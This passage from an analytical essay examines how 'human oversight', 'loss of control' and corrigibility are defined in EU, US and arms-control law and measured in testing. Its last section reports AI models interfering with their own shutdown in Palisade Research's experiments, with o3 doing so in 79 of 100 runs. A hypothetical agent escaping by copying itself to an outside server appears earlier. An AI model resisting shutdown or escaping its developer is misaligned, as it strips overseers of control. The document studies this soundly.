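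Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a similar worry about "AI safety". If the term covers only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation of their current products. They propose one broad definition, which helps when the existing definition is too narrow. It doesn't address the supplier's trick, which depends on a definition that is too broad.

People can also misunderstand each other even when they are honest. A supplier promises "human oversight", meaning that its staff review the records every month. The hospital thinks this means somebody is watching at night, so it sends its own night staff home. Each definition suits the purpose of the side using it, but a patient is harmed because nobody is watching.

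Defenders of separate definitions can answer part of this. The hospital's contract could say who watches, at what hours, and what they can stop, which would apply Chalmers's method to drafting. Anyone who publishes a score could state its intended purpose and whether one feature can make up for another. A single official definition wouldn't remove the temptation either, because companies would have a strong interest in making it easy to meet.

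The answer is weaker outside contracts and technical papers. Advertisements leave out subscripts and footnotes, and readers will take "human oversight" in whatever sense reassures them most. A better protection is to reserve the general word for the demanding sense and give plainer names to the senses that are easier to satisfy. Baum and Laux do this when they call the clerk a human in the loop but not an overseer. Her office could still truthfully say that a person approves every decision, and the supplier could say that the engineer has a stop button. The silent agent's developer could say that the agent shuts down on request, without calling it corrigible.

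## What the choice changes in law and policy

A supplier who uses "human oversight" loosely may mislead a customer, but a legislator's wording has wider effects because it determines who pays a fine and whether a claimant can challenge a wrong refusal. Legislators also have to draft rules knowing that organisations will look for the cheapest way to comply.

### Rules, standards and open texture

In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave an influential account of the choice between precise rules and open standards. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow argued that the two differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Whoever writes a rule does this before anyone acts. Under a standard, a court does much of it afterwards, and until then drivers must guess or pay for advice.

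Rules therefore make most sense for situations that come up often. Suppose a law requires "effective oversight", and each office spends €2,000 on legal advice about what that means. Ten offices would spend €20,000, which is probably less than a detailed rule would cost to write. Ten thousand offices would spend €20 million, which would be enough for a regulator to write a very good rule.

Choosing between a rule and a standard is separate from choosing between a strict definition and a cluster. A strict definition can use open terms, as when Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge, and a cluster with a threshold rule can be applied as mechanically as a speed limit.

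| | Exact terms | Open terms |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition required | A training certificate, a written mandate and at least 60 seconds per decision | Enough knowledge, power and self-control for the role, and suitable intentions |
| Enough features required | Any five boxes out of eight | A court weighs all the circumstances |

People who say that strict definitions give fair notice but are easy to meet on paper usually have the top left box in mind. An office can check those conditions before it buys a system, but it can also meet them on paper by buying training certificates. A court that weighs all the circumstances is harder to fool because it can ask whether anyone learned from the training, but the office gets the court's answer only after a claimant sues.

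Careful drafting can't remove the problem. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but whoever wrote it may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Someone then has to choose between quiet in the park and children's enjoyment of it, a choice the rule's drafter hadn't made. Hart called this feature of legal language "open texture". The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is "in use". That phrase is clear enough for a scanner that a doctor switches on and off, but less clear for an agent that runs all night and starts other agents.

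### What judges do with lists of factors

American courts have long used lists of factors. Each of the 13 federal circuits has its own list for deciding whether a trademark is likely to confuse customers. The lists range from six factors in the Eighth and Tenth Circuits to 13 in the Federal Circuit. Judges typically say that no single factor is decisive, so the tests look like cluster definitions with open terms.

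Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, analysed 331 federal district court opinions from 2000 to 2004 and found that a few factors decided the cases. If a judge found that the similarity of the marks didn't favour confusion, the trademark owner in practice lost the test, whatever the other factors. A finding that the relatedness of the goods didn't favour confusion was nearly as decisive. A finding that the defendant acted in bad faith was decisive in the owner's favour, even in the Second Circuit, which had declared intent "irrelevant".

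Beebe concludes that judges reach a result from a few core factors and then "stampede" the others to match it. Agreement between the factors doesn't prove this, because the facts themselves may line up. For example, a company that wants to deceive customers will tend to choose a similar name for a similar product. But if the other factors rarely change the result, a lawyer who argues all 13 is mostly wasting the client's money. Beebe cites psychological research in which simple rules of thumb sometimes do better than elaborate weighing, so he doesn't regard the shortcut as stupid.

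He also found significant differences between circuits in how judges applied their tests and who won. Some of the lists have odd histories. A defendant in an influential Second Circuit case argued that its products were of high quality, so the judge considered quality, and courts have since questioned how it relates to confusion. The Fifth Circuit's list omits customer sophistication, apparently because that was the issue on appeal and the court discussed it separately.

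Beebe studied only reported opinions, and 33 per cent of them came from the Second Circuit and another 16 per cent from the Ninth, according to notes on a talk he gave, *Barton Beebe and discussion on dilution* (2006). Trademark cases also differ from disputes about AI. Still, they suggest that judges may turn an open list of features for human oversight into a required core with optional features. Organisations would then have to read hundreds of judgments to find out what the core was.

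### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's provision on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". The people whom the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns to this role must be enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies.
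2. Remain aware that they may rely too much on its output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

This looks like a strict list, because it neither offers a choice between the five abilities nor specifies how many are enough. The Commission's summary, which isn't legally binding, reads much the same way: people "must be able to monitor, interpret, and override the system". But the summary leaves out the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which qualify the list and could let a provider omit an ability for two different reasons.

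One reason to omit an ability is that it is irrelevant. A stop button adds nothing to a tool that ranks job applicants once a year and then switches itself off. The other reason is that a different ability makes up for the missing one, as when a provider argues that overseers needn't understand a system because they have an excellent stop button. The article doesn't mention such trade-offs, and the word "effectively" counts against this one, since it would leave overseers in the engineer's position.

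The article is therefore probably best read as requiring effective oversight, with the five abilities as the normal means to it, each to the extent that the system's risks make it relevant. A provider could argue that explaining a complicated model to overseers would cost too much to be proportionate. This argument is weak because the article ties oversight measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use and doesn't mention cost. But the wording doesn't rule it out, and a court may have to decide.

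The second ability is easy to have. The clerk may know that she relies on the system too much and still have only ten seconds to do anything about it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is also hard to establish when an overseer has even this awareness.

The fifth ability is relevant to the agent that finishes a dangerous step before it stops. Reaching a "safe state" might well require finishing the step, so Article 14 doesn't demand the fastest possible stop. But it refers to a stop button or a similar procedure that people can use, and a procedure the designers planned fits that description better than an exception the agent invents for itself.

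For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 adds a much more exact rule. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these two people are gates, although the rule appears under the heading "human oversight". A second gate helps much only if the people are good at the job and make different mistakes. If each independently misses one false match in ten, together they miss one in 100. If each misses nine in ten, as the clerk might, together they still miss 81 in 100. The competence requirement therefore matters more than the requirement for two people. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate.

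Article 14 mostly concerns the design of the system, while Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for assigning competent, trained staff with enough authority (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The provider is therefore mainly at fault for the engineer's unreadable display, and the clerk's office for her lack of training.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, describes Article 14 as a "capability standard", under which somebody must actually be able to override the system. He reports that draft Commission guidelines take the same approach to classification, so a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person placed between it and its effects can't overturn its output. But outsiders can see only procedures, such as who was assigned and who attended the training. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted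 for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, though presumably all of them had medical training.

Bauer suggests that providers could show their confidence by promising to pay if the human safeguard fails. The promised sum has to exceed the loss, because clients can't always prove a failure. If a client stands to lose €100,000 and can prove only half of all failures, the provider must promise €200,000 to cover the loss on average. But some courts would reduce that to the actual loss. English courts can enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest, although Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skills as one.

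### New dates and equivalent protection

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

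The main reasons the EU gave were that technical standards and national authorities were late. In Kaplow's terms, it had passed an open standard and was relying on other bodies to write the detailed rules. Companies would have had to comply before those rules existed. Guidance can fill part of the gap. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has devoted its *Human oversight guideline* to Article 14.

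A product's launch date will also affect whether the new requirements apply. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a hiring tool on the market before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change. The exact date gives companies clear notice, but also a reason to launch early and avoid changing the design.

The 2026 regulation weakened a duty that affects the clerk's position. The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under the new text, organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they needn't guarantee any specific level for any individual. An office could comply by sending its staff on a course, even if one of them learned nothing from it. High-risk systems must still have competent overseers under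 a separate requirement.

Another amendment lets the Commission limit requirements of the AI Act, including Article 14, for some AI in regulated products where a product law gives equivalent or higher protection. The product law must protect people at least as well as the particular requirement being limited, and the overall level of protection must not fall. For example, a medical device law with excellent rules on data couldn't replace the rules on oversight unless it protected patients just as well against the risks that oversight addresses.

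### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers take this to require a human in the loop.

The two articles give organisations opposite incentives. Under Article 22, adding a person may take a decision outside the rule, so a company can gain from a token human. Under Article 14, the system is high-risk because of its use, and a token human satisfies none of the five requirements. People affected by decisions with some human involvement may lose the GDPR's additional protections for automated decisions. *Humanwashing* raises the concern that they have no GDPR protection at all, which is too strong, because any use of personal data must follow the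 regulation's general principles and have a legal basis.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this route harder to use in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

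The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only when all three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. But the court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

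The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, having made no decision, wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court thought this would leave a gap in people's protection and a way to circumvent the law. So a definition with three necessary conditions can be hard to evade if judges interpret each condition in light of its purpose.

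This approach leaves companies with less certainty. As the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The same score might not count if banks gave it little weight, and SCHUFA doesn't control how much weight they give it. "Draws strongly" is also a matter of degree. The court didn't have to say whether a lender that followed the score in 70 per cent of cases would draw on it strongly.

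The ruling might help people whose applications go to the clerk. If she approves nearly everything the system recommends, a claimant could argue that the recommendation already determines the result. The argument might fail, because the court was concerned about a gap between two organisations, and here one office runs the system and employs the clerk. If it succeeded, the office would need a legal basis for automated decisions and suitable safeguards, including a right to human intervention, which the clerk's ten-second review would be unlikely to satisfy.

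### Reporting a loss of control

Laws on the most capable AI models can require action only after harm occurs or as soon as there are signs of danger. Acting on signs of danger calls for more judgement, because harm is easier to establish.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk that companies should assess before anyone is harmed, and mentions possible sources such as deception and self-replication. Its open-ended description of the risk is less troubling than it would be in a criminal law, because companies use it to plan and such codes have limited legal effect under the 2026 regulation.

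California's Senate Bill 53 uses a later and clearer trigger. It counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, though it doesn't define "loss of control". A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes "evading the control" of the developer or user, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

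The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took an approach in between. It listed events such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a critical failure of technical controls, and counted them as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. When the governor signed the Act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

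Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which escapes from its developer and then does nothing, escaped by copying itself to an outside server. The Code's description of lost control fits this case well, since the developer can no longer shut the agent down. California's item on loss of control doesn't apply because nobody is hurt, but its item on deception might if the agent tricked its developer. New York's 2025 wording probably covers the escape if the developer accepts that it is evidence of greater risk.

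An incident has to meet only one item on the Californian list. But the item on loss of control requires an injury, so an escape that hurts no one doesn't count under it, however spectacular. This spares developers from reporting every odd action of a model. It also means that the state may not learn about some of the escapes that people could have learned from with the least harm.

### Why states left "control" open

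Diplomats have argued about similar words for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36 coined "meaningful human control". He and the researcher Heather Roff later named several essentials: predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, an opportunity for timely human action, and mechanisms for accountability. Moyes presented the phrase as a starting point for states' commitments, and philosophers later attached the more ambitious tracking and tracing conditions to it.

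The United States preferred another phrase. Since 2012, a Department of Defense directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment without having control, for example when she decides to send a weapon into an area but can't control which vehicles it then hits. "Appropriate" also allows very little human involvement in some circumstances, while "meaningful" suggests a minimum.

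Project Ploughshares reports that the United States and some other influential countries feared that a requirement of meaningful control would invite scrutiny of their existing weapons and slow their responses. Roff herself later complained that the phrase had come to mean a kind of physical control that nobody expects over weapons in general. People might then prefer an older weapon that does more harm, simply because a human presses the button.

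The talks work by consensus, so states looked for wording that every state could accept. The guiding principles they adopted in 2019 use the term "human-machine interaction" and make its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon. In 2025, the chair of the expert group circulated a draft that combined the rival terms in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026.

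Leaving the terms open kept the main military powers in the talks. It let the United States protect its existing systems, while states that wanted a ban could keep arguing for a demanding interpretation. It also avoided fixing a rule for technology that was changing quickly. But it also produced a commitment that would be hard for any state to break. There is a real danger of the agreement in words only that Chalmers describes, because two governments could endorse the same sentence and deploy very different weapons.

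Open terms can still have force if tied to existing law. A US-led political declaration on military AI calls for "appropriate care". According to Project Ploughshares, the law professor Leah West argues that commanders must use predictable systems, have more than a basic understanding of the technology, and hold back a system that might violate the laws of war, even if this puts their own forces at greater risk. A commander who ignores those laws could face criminal charges. Project Ploughshares finds the American terms vague and wants a binding treaty, but a treaty that used "meaningful human control" without further detail would also leave a lot for courts to decide.

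### Oversight on paper

In a 2022 article, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate without making them safer. *Humanwashing* quotes his conclusion that they create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm.

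Changing the definition would only partly answer Green's criticism. If a law required overseers to be able to recognise errors, an agency could still simply assert that its staff can. Green proposed moving the burden of proof to agencies. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would have to review both. This would help under almost any definition, but it would also delay some beneficial algorithms.

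*Humanwashing* compares vague claims about human involvement to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The paper attributes the problem to the phrase "in the loop". In everyday use, keeping someone "in the loop" means keeping them informed, while a control loop in engineering sends instructions back to the machine. If a law required a human "in the loop" without defining the phrase, an organisation could claim to comply by copying someone into its emails, even if that person had no control over the machine.

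The paper also cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI systems together did worse than whichever was better alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people reduced performance. This is good evidence against assuming that a human makes decisions more accurate, but weaker evidence against oversight itself, because average accuracy isn't its only purpose. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster.

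One of the paper's examples is a regulation that gave companies a reason to claim a human in the loop. This appears to be the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, so companies could anticipate the loophole but never got to use it.

### The clerk and the engineer under three statutes

Consider three hypothetical statutes that regulate the clerk's office and the engineer's employer. The first requires an overseer to have a training certificate, a written mandate, a working means of rejecting or stopping the output, and at least 60 seconds for each decision. The second requires courts to weigh the eight features of oversight, with no threshold. The third adopts the earlier mixed rule, which requires recognition of failure, the power to stop or change the outcome, and any three of the other six features.

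| Statute | Clerk | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditions | Fails until she has a certificate and 60 seconds | Passes if he has the certificate and the mandate |
| Open list of factors | Uncertain, with five features | Probably passes, with seven |
| Required core and further factors | Fails | Fails |

Under the first statute, the clerk's office can work out as soon as the law takes effect what it has to provide. A short course and 50 more seconds will satisfy the law, even if the clerk learns nothing and spends the extra time waiting. The engineer's employer may have to do nothing, because nobody thought to require a readable display. Legislators could add that requirement and others later, but they would add each new one only after an accident had shown it was needed.

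The second statute lets a court consider that the clerk's 60 seconds are useless. But Beebe's findings suggest that the court may decide on one or two features and interpret the rest to fit. If the engineer misses a failure and someone is hurt, a judge may well decide that recognising failures was the decisive feature. His employer, which had counted seven of the eight features and thought it was safe, would learn this only after the injury, and if nobody is hurt, the question may never come up.

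Under the third statute, both employers know in advance what their problem is and have some freedom over the optional features. However, the statute is only as good as its definition of recognising failure, and that term is open to interpretation. If the employer has to prove that its overseer can recognise failure, as Green's proposal suggests, a certificate won't be enough.

The wording should also specify the conditions under which the clerk must be able to recognise errors. Suppose she takes a good course and can now find errors when she has half an hour for each file. If the statute doesn't specify the conditions, she would pass because she has both required features and four of the others (a role, a view of each decision, authority and good intentions), even though she still lacks time and independence. The office could then keep the ten-second limit. She would not pass if the statute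 required her to recognise errors in the time her managers actually give her.

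## What the choice changes in testing and measurement

An employer that has to prove its overseers can recognise errors needs a way to measure this, and the result depends partly on how the tester defines oversight. Two testers could watch the same engineer for the same week, and one could honestly score his oversight at 80 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

### From a disputed word to a score

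Political scientists have long had the same trouble with the word "democracy". *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels in going from a disputed word to a number. The first is the "background concept", the whole range of meanings people attach to the word. The second is the one definition a researcher chooses from that range and spells out. The third is the indicator, a procedure for scoring cases under that definition, and the fourth is the scores.

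Suppose a tester wants to know how well the clerk oversees benefit decisions. The background concept includes everything people mean by human oversight, from approving each decision to reading the records at the end of the year. The tester defines it narrowly, as the extent to which the clerk stops the system's wrong decisions before they take effect. For his indicator, he secretly adds 20 wrong decisions to her normal work and counts how many she rejects. If she rejects three, she scores 15 per cent.

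The tester's managers could object that the planted errors were much harder to spot than real ones, or that her definition is too narrow because oversight also means having a person who answers to the claimant. Adcock and Collier treat only the first kind of objection as a matter of measurement. Their example is Mexico before 2000, the year the long-governing party lost the presidency. Someone who thinks 5 out of 10 is the wrong democracy score for that period may be criticising the scoring, or may want a different definition of democracy. The tester could answer the first objection by planting easier errors, but planting more errors would not answer the second.

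Scores can still give people a reason to improve a definition. Some elected governments in Central and South America did well on measures based on elections, although the army controlled whole areas of policy. Researchers responded by adding to their definition the condition that an elected government must actually have the power to govern. The clerk's tester might have to add a similar condition if he found that a clerk rejected all 20 wrong decisions but the office paid them out anyway.

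The same indicator can also mean different things in different settings. In a study of political participation in five countries, researchers used party membership as an indicator in four of them but campaign work in the United States, where belonging to a party means something else. Similarly, the time an overseer takes to step in is a good indicator for a factory robot, but less useful for a tool that ranks university applicants, where it hardly matters whether she steps in within a second or within a few days.

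*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who evaluate AI systems often go straight from the background concept to a test without writing down a definition first. The workers who helped build two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models received only a general definition of a stereotype, so each had to decide whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype. Tests of whether a model repeats its training data have a similar gap, because somebody has to decide how long a repeated passage must be to count. A model that repeats 40 tokens (words or parts of words) fails under a limit of 30 and passes under a limit of 50.

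Wallach and colleagues support this with examples rather than a survey, so they don't establish how often testers skip the definition. Their reason for writing one down is still good, even if the problem is fairly rare. Most people affected by a system can't read scoring code, but they can read a definition and object to it. A claimant who saw the definition in the clerk's test might point out that it covers wrong decisions but not decisions that arrive three months late.

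### The scoring rule that goes with each definition

A definition with several features needs a rule for combining them. Wallach and colleagues call the fit between that rule and the concept "structural validity". When they measure how much demeaning language a system produces, they add up the demeaning expressions, which is reasonable because each one makes the output worse. Adding up the features of an overseer is harder to justify.

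In *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, Goertz and Mahoney (2004) connect the conditions of a strict definition with a logical AND. They use Theda Skocpol's definition of a social revolution, which requires a revolt from below, a rapid transformation of the state, and a rapid transformation of the class structure. If each condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1, the usual way to calculate AND is to take the lowest score. A case that scored 0.9 on the first two conditions and 0.2 on the third would then be a social revolution only to degree 0.2.

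Family resemblance needs a different rule. If a case must have at least *m* features, Goertz and Mahoney let each feature contribute at most 1/*m*, add up the contributions, and cap the total at 1:

Y = min(X₁ + X₂ + …, 1).

With a threshold of two features out of four, each contributes up to 0.5, so any two are enough for full membership.

Much depends on the rule. Suppose the engineer scores 0.9 on seven of the eight features of oversight and 0.1 on recognising failure.

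| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | The smallest of the eight | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | Eighth root of 0.9⁷ × 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Average | 6.4 ÷ 8 | 0.80 |
| Any five of eight | 6.4 ÷ 5 = 1.28, capped at 1 | 1.00 |

The lowest score suits a strict definition, and the capped sum suits a cluster definition with no required core. Under the capped sum, a man who almost never knows when his system has failed gets a perfect score as an overseer. Raising the threshold from five features to eight lowers his score to 6.4 ÷ 8, or 0.80, which is just the average of his feature scores. Both rules then give a 1 only to someone who is perfect on all eight features, but they still give different scores to nearly everyone else.

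People sometimes choose the geometric mean as a compromise because it falls to zero if any feature is zero, but high scores on other features can still offset a very low one. A colleague who scores 0.6 on every feature gets 0.60 under each of the first three rules, so the engineer is ahead on the average and the geometric mean, and behind only on the lowest score. The engineer's score for recognising failure would have to drop to about 0.035 before he came second on the geometric mean.

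Some rules are hybrids, similar to the mixed definition of oversight with a required core. *Exercises for Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)* (Goertz, 2022) discusses the one that V-Dem, a large project that measures democracy, uses to classify countries. A country counts as a democracy if it scores above 0.5 on an overall index of electoral democracy and reaches a minimum on two separate measures, one for multiparty elections and one for free and fair elections. The researchers required nothing else, so that a country's strengths could offset its other weaknesses.

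Goertz asks whether the two extra requirements are an admission that the index doesn't work. They needn't be, since a researcher may want an index for comparing democracies and a stricter rule for deciding which countries are democracies at all. His other criticism is harder to answer. V-Dem describes multiparty elections as indispensable to democracy, but its diagram joins them to the other components with plus signs. If elections are indispensable, he says, the components should be multiplied, so that a country with no elections scores zero regardless of the other components.

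Multiplying scores doesn't always prevent a high score from making up for a low one either. The political scientist Tatu Vanhanen multiplied a country's scores for electoral competition and participation, divided the product by 100, and required a result of at least 5. A country that scored 10 for competition and 60 for participation would get 6, even though nine in ten voters had backed the same party. Vanhanen therefore also required at least 30 for competition and 10 for participation, so this country would fail on competition.

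### When one strength can stand in for another

Compensation is easiest to defend when two things do the same job. Goertz and Mahoney give an example from Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that share a resource, such as a fishery. These communities need both to monitor who takes what and to punish people who take too much, so excellent monitoring can't make up for never punishing anyone. But either the members or guards they pay can do the monitoring.

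The same structure suits oversight. A tester could score each job by the best of the alternative ways of doing it, then take the lowest job score as the overall score. If the engineer's employer installs an alarm that scores 0.8 for recognising failures, his score for that job rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and so does his overall score. If the employer instead spends the money on raising his other seven features, such as his title and the time he has, from 0.9 to 1, his average rises from 0.80 to 0.89, but his lowest score stays at 0.10 because he is no better at recognising failures.

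Averages are also useful for measuring a single feature. Goertz (2020) explains in *Social Science Concepts and Measurement* that a good definition lists everything essential without repetition, whereas redundancy is helpful when several indicators measure the same feature. A tester might give the engineer three sets of simulated failures and average the results, so that an unlucky day matters less. The tester can consistently do this and still refuse to average the result with the engineer's authority, because authority doesn't help with a failure he hasn't noticed.

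The lowest score has problems too. It would not change if the engineer lost most of his authority and fell from 0.9 to 0.2 on that feature, although he would clearly be worse off. Measurement error also tends to push it below its true value. If an overseer deserves 0.8 on all eight features, and a test independently scores each one 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, her lowest score will be 0.7 about 96 per cent of the time.

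For these reasons, a tester should publish the eight scores as well as any total. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) makes a related point about software that would check AI systems against the law and pass on any faults for automatic repair. A verdict of "non-compliant" or a single compliance score would not show where the repairs should start. Similarly, a total would not show a manager who can make only one improvement this year which one to choose.

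### Checklists and experiments

A checklist is the easiest way to produce the scores. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare checklists with experiments as ways of checking whether an organisation meets Article 14 of the AI Act. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. In an experiment, she would watch the system for a set time while testers recorded whether she detected wrong outputs, intervened when she should, and corrected the errors accurately.

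| | Checklist | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | That certain equipment, training and procedures exist | How well people perform under the conditions of the test |
| What it costs | Little, once someone has written a good list | Staff time and expertise in studying people, perhaps again after each update or change of staff |
| What it can miss | Whether any of this helps the overseer to catch errors | How she performs in other settings, or on harms with no agreed right answer |

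Langer, Lazar and Baum argue without data of their own, but the danger they see in checklists is real. An auditor can tick all three of their sample items for an overseer who never catches anything. A longer list wouldn't necessarily help, because it could add more requirements about her skills or the length of her shifts without testing what she notices.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, show how easily a compliance scheme can omit experiments on human oversight. They match the Act's requirements with methods of verifying them, and label each method either a control, which concerns processes and safeguards, or a test of how something performs. All seven methods they list for human agency and oversight are controls, including a manual override, supervisory control and an audit trail. For technical robustness, five of the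 seven are tests. They regard controls and tests as complementary and don't claim that their list is complete. But an organisation that followed it would test its software under stress without similarly testing the people who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

Experiments require someone to decide what counts as an error, which is hard for fairness because its definitions can't all be satisfied at once. Results may also not carry over from one job to another. Watching an autonomous vehicle takes hours of sustained attention, while overseeing a hiring tool may take some skill in moral reasoning. Langer, Lazar and Baum also worry that small companies may avoid useful AI systems if they can't tell what the law requires. But they point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if the organisation can justify its choice afterwards as the best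 available.

They suggest using an experiment where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. How much testing this takes depends on the definition. Under a strict definition, an auditor who finds that the stop button is broken can end the audit, because no result on the other features could change the verdict. If the definition averages the features instead, she has to measure all of them. A strict definition therefore makes bad arrangements easy to reject, and the more demanding experiments are needed only for those that look good on paper.

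### What radiologists did with wrong suggestions

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

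| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last column is close to what an inspector of oversight would want to know. Everyone in the study had medical training and was free to ignore the suggestion, so they could all easily have passed a checklist. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong and almost none when it was correct, so a test that used only correct suggestions would have missed this difference.

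These figures don't show how often radiologists miss errors in a hospital. The readers also misread about a fifth of the scans when the suggestion was right, so some of their mistakes probably had nothing to do with the computer. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a real product. Readers who saw errors less often might trust the system even more, or they might have fewer hard cases to get wrong.

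A graded definition can use these results directly, by giving the very experienced group 0.46 for recognising failure and the inexperienced group 0.20. A strict definition first needs a threshold. If recognising at least 60 per cent of errors were a necessary condition, all three groups would fail on average, and the verdict would not show that the very experienced group did better.

An office could test its own staff in a similar way, although the effort required would vary a great deal. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the clerk misses fewer than one error in 20, the office would have to plant 59 errors, and she would have to catch every one. If it planted an error in one of every 100 decisions, so that she didn't come to expect them, the test would need 5,900 decisions. At ten seconds each, that is about 16 hours of her ordinary work. The office would also have to count the correct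 decisions she rejects, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch all 59 errors. The engineer is much harder to test. If his system fails twice a year, waiting for 59 real failures would take almost 30 years, so his employer would have to simulate them and hope that he behaves the same way when a failure is real.

### Models that interfere with their own shutdown

AI systems are easier to test than people in one respect, because a tester can put them in the same situation a hundred times. In mid-2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, repeatedly tested how language models respond to a shutdown. It gave the models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, it displayed a notice that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The researchers recorded whether the model let the shutdown happen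 or interfered with it.

OpenAI's o3 model interfered with being shut down in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't mention allowing it. When the instructions asked it to allow shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this was self-preservation. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in Palisade's test and concluded that the model was trying to finish the maths problems, which it treated as its main task. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini stopped interfering, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Gemini and o3 also complied when shutting down was itself part of the task.

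Changing the instructions removed the behaviour, which is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused much of it. But in a longer paper covering 13 models, Palisade's researchers reported that some interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates depended heavily on how clear the instruction was. They were also higher when the instruction was in the system prompt, where operators put standing orders, than when it was in the user's message, though most operators would expect the opposite. Companies have since replaced the 2025 models, so these rates aren't a guide to current systems.

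Nobody wrote the competing definitions of corrigibility with this test in mind, and applying them takes some judgement. The table uses o3's results.

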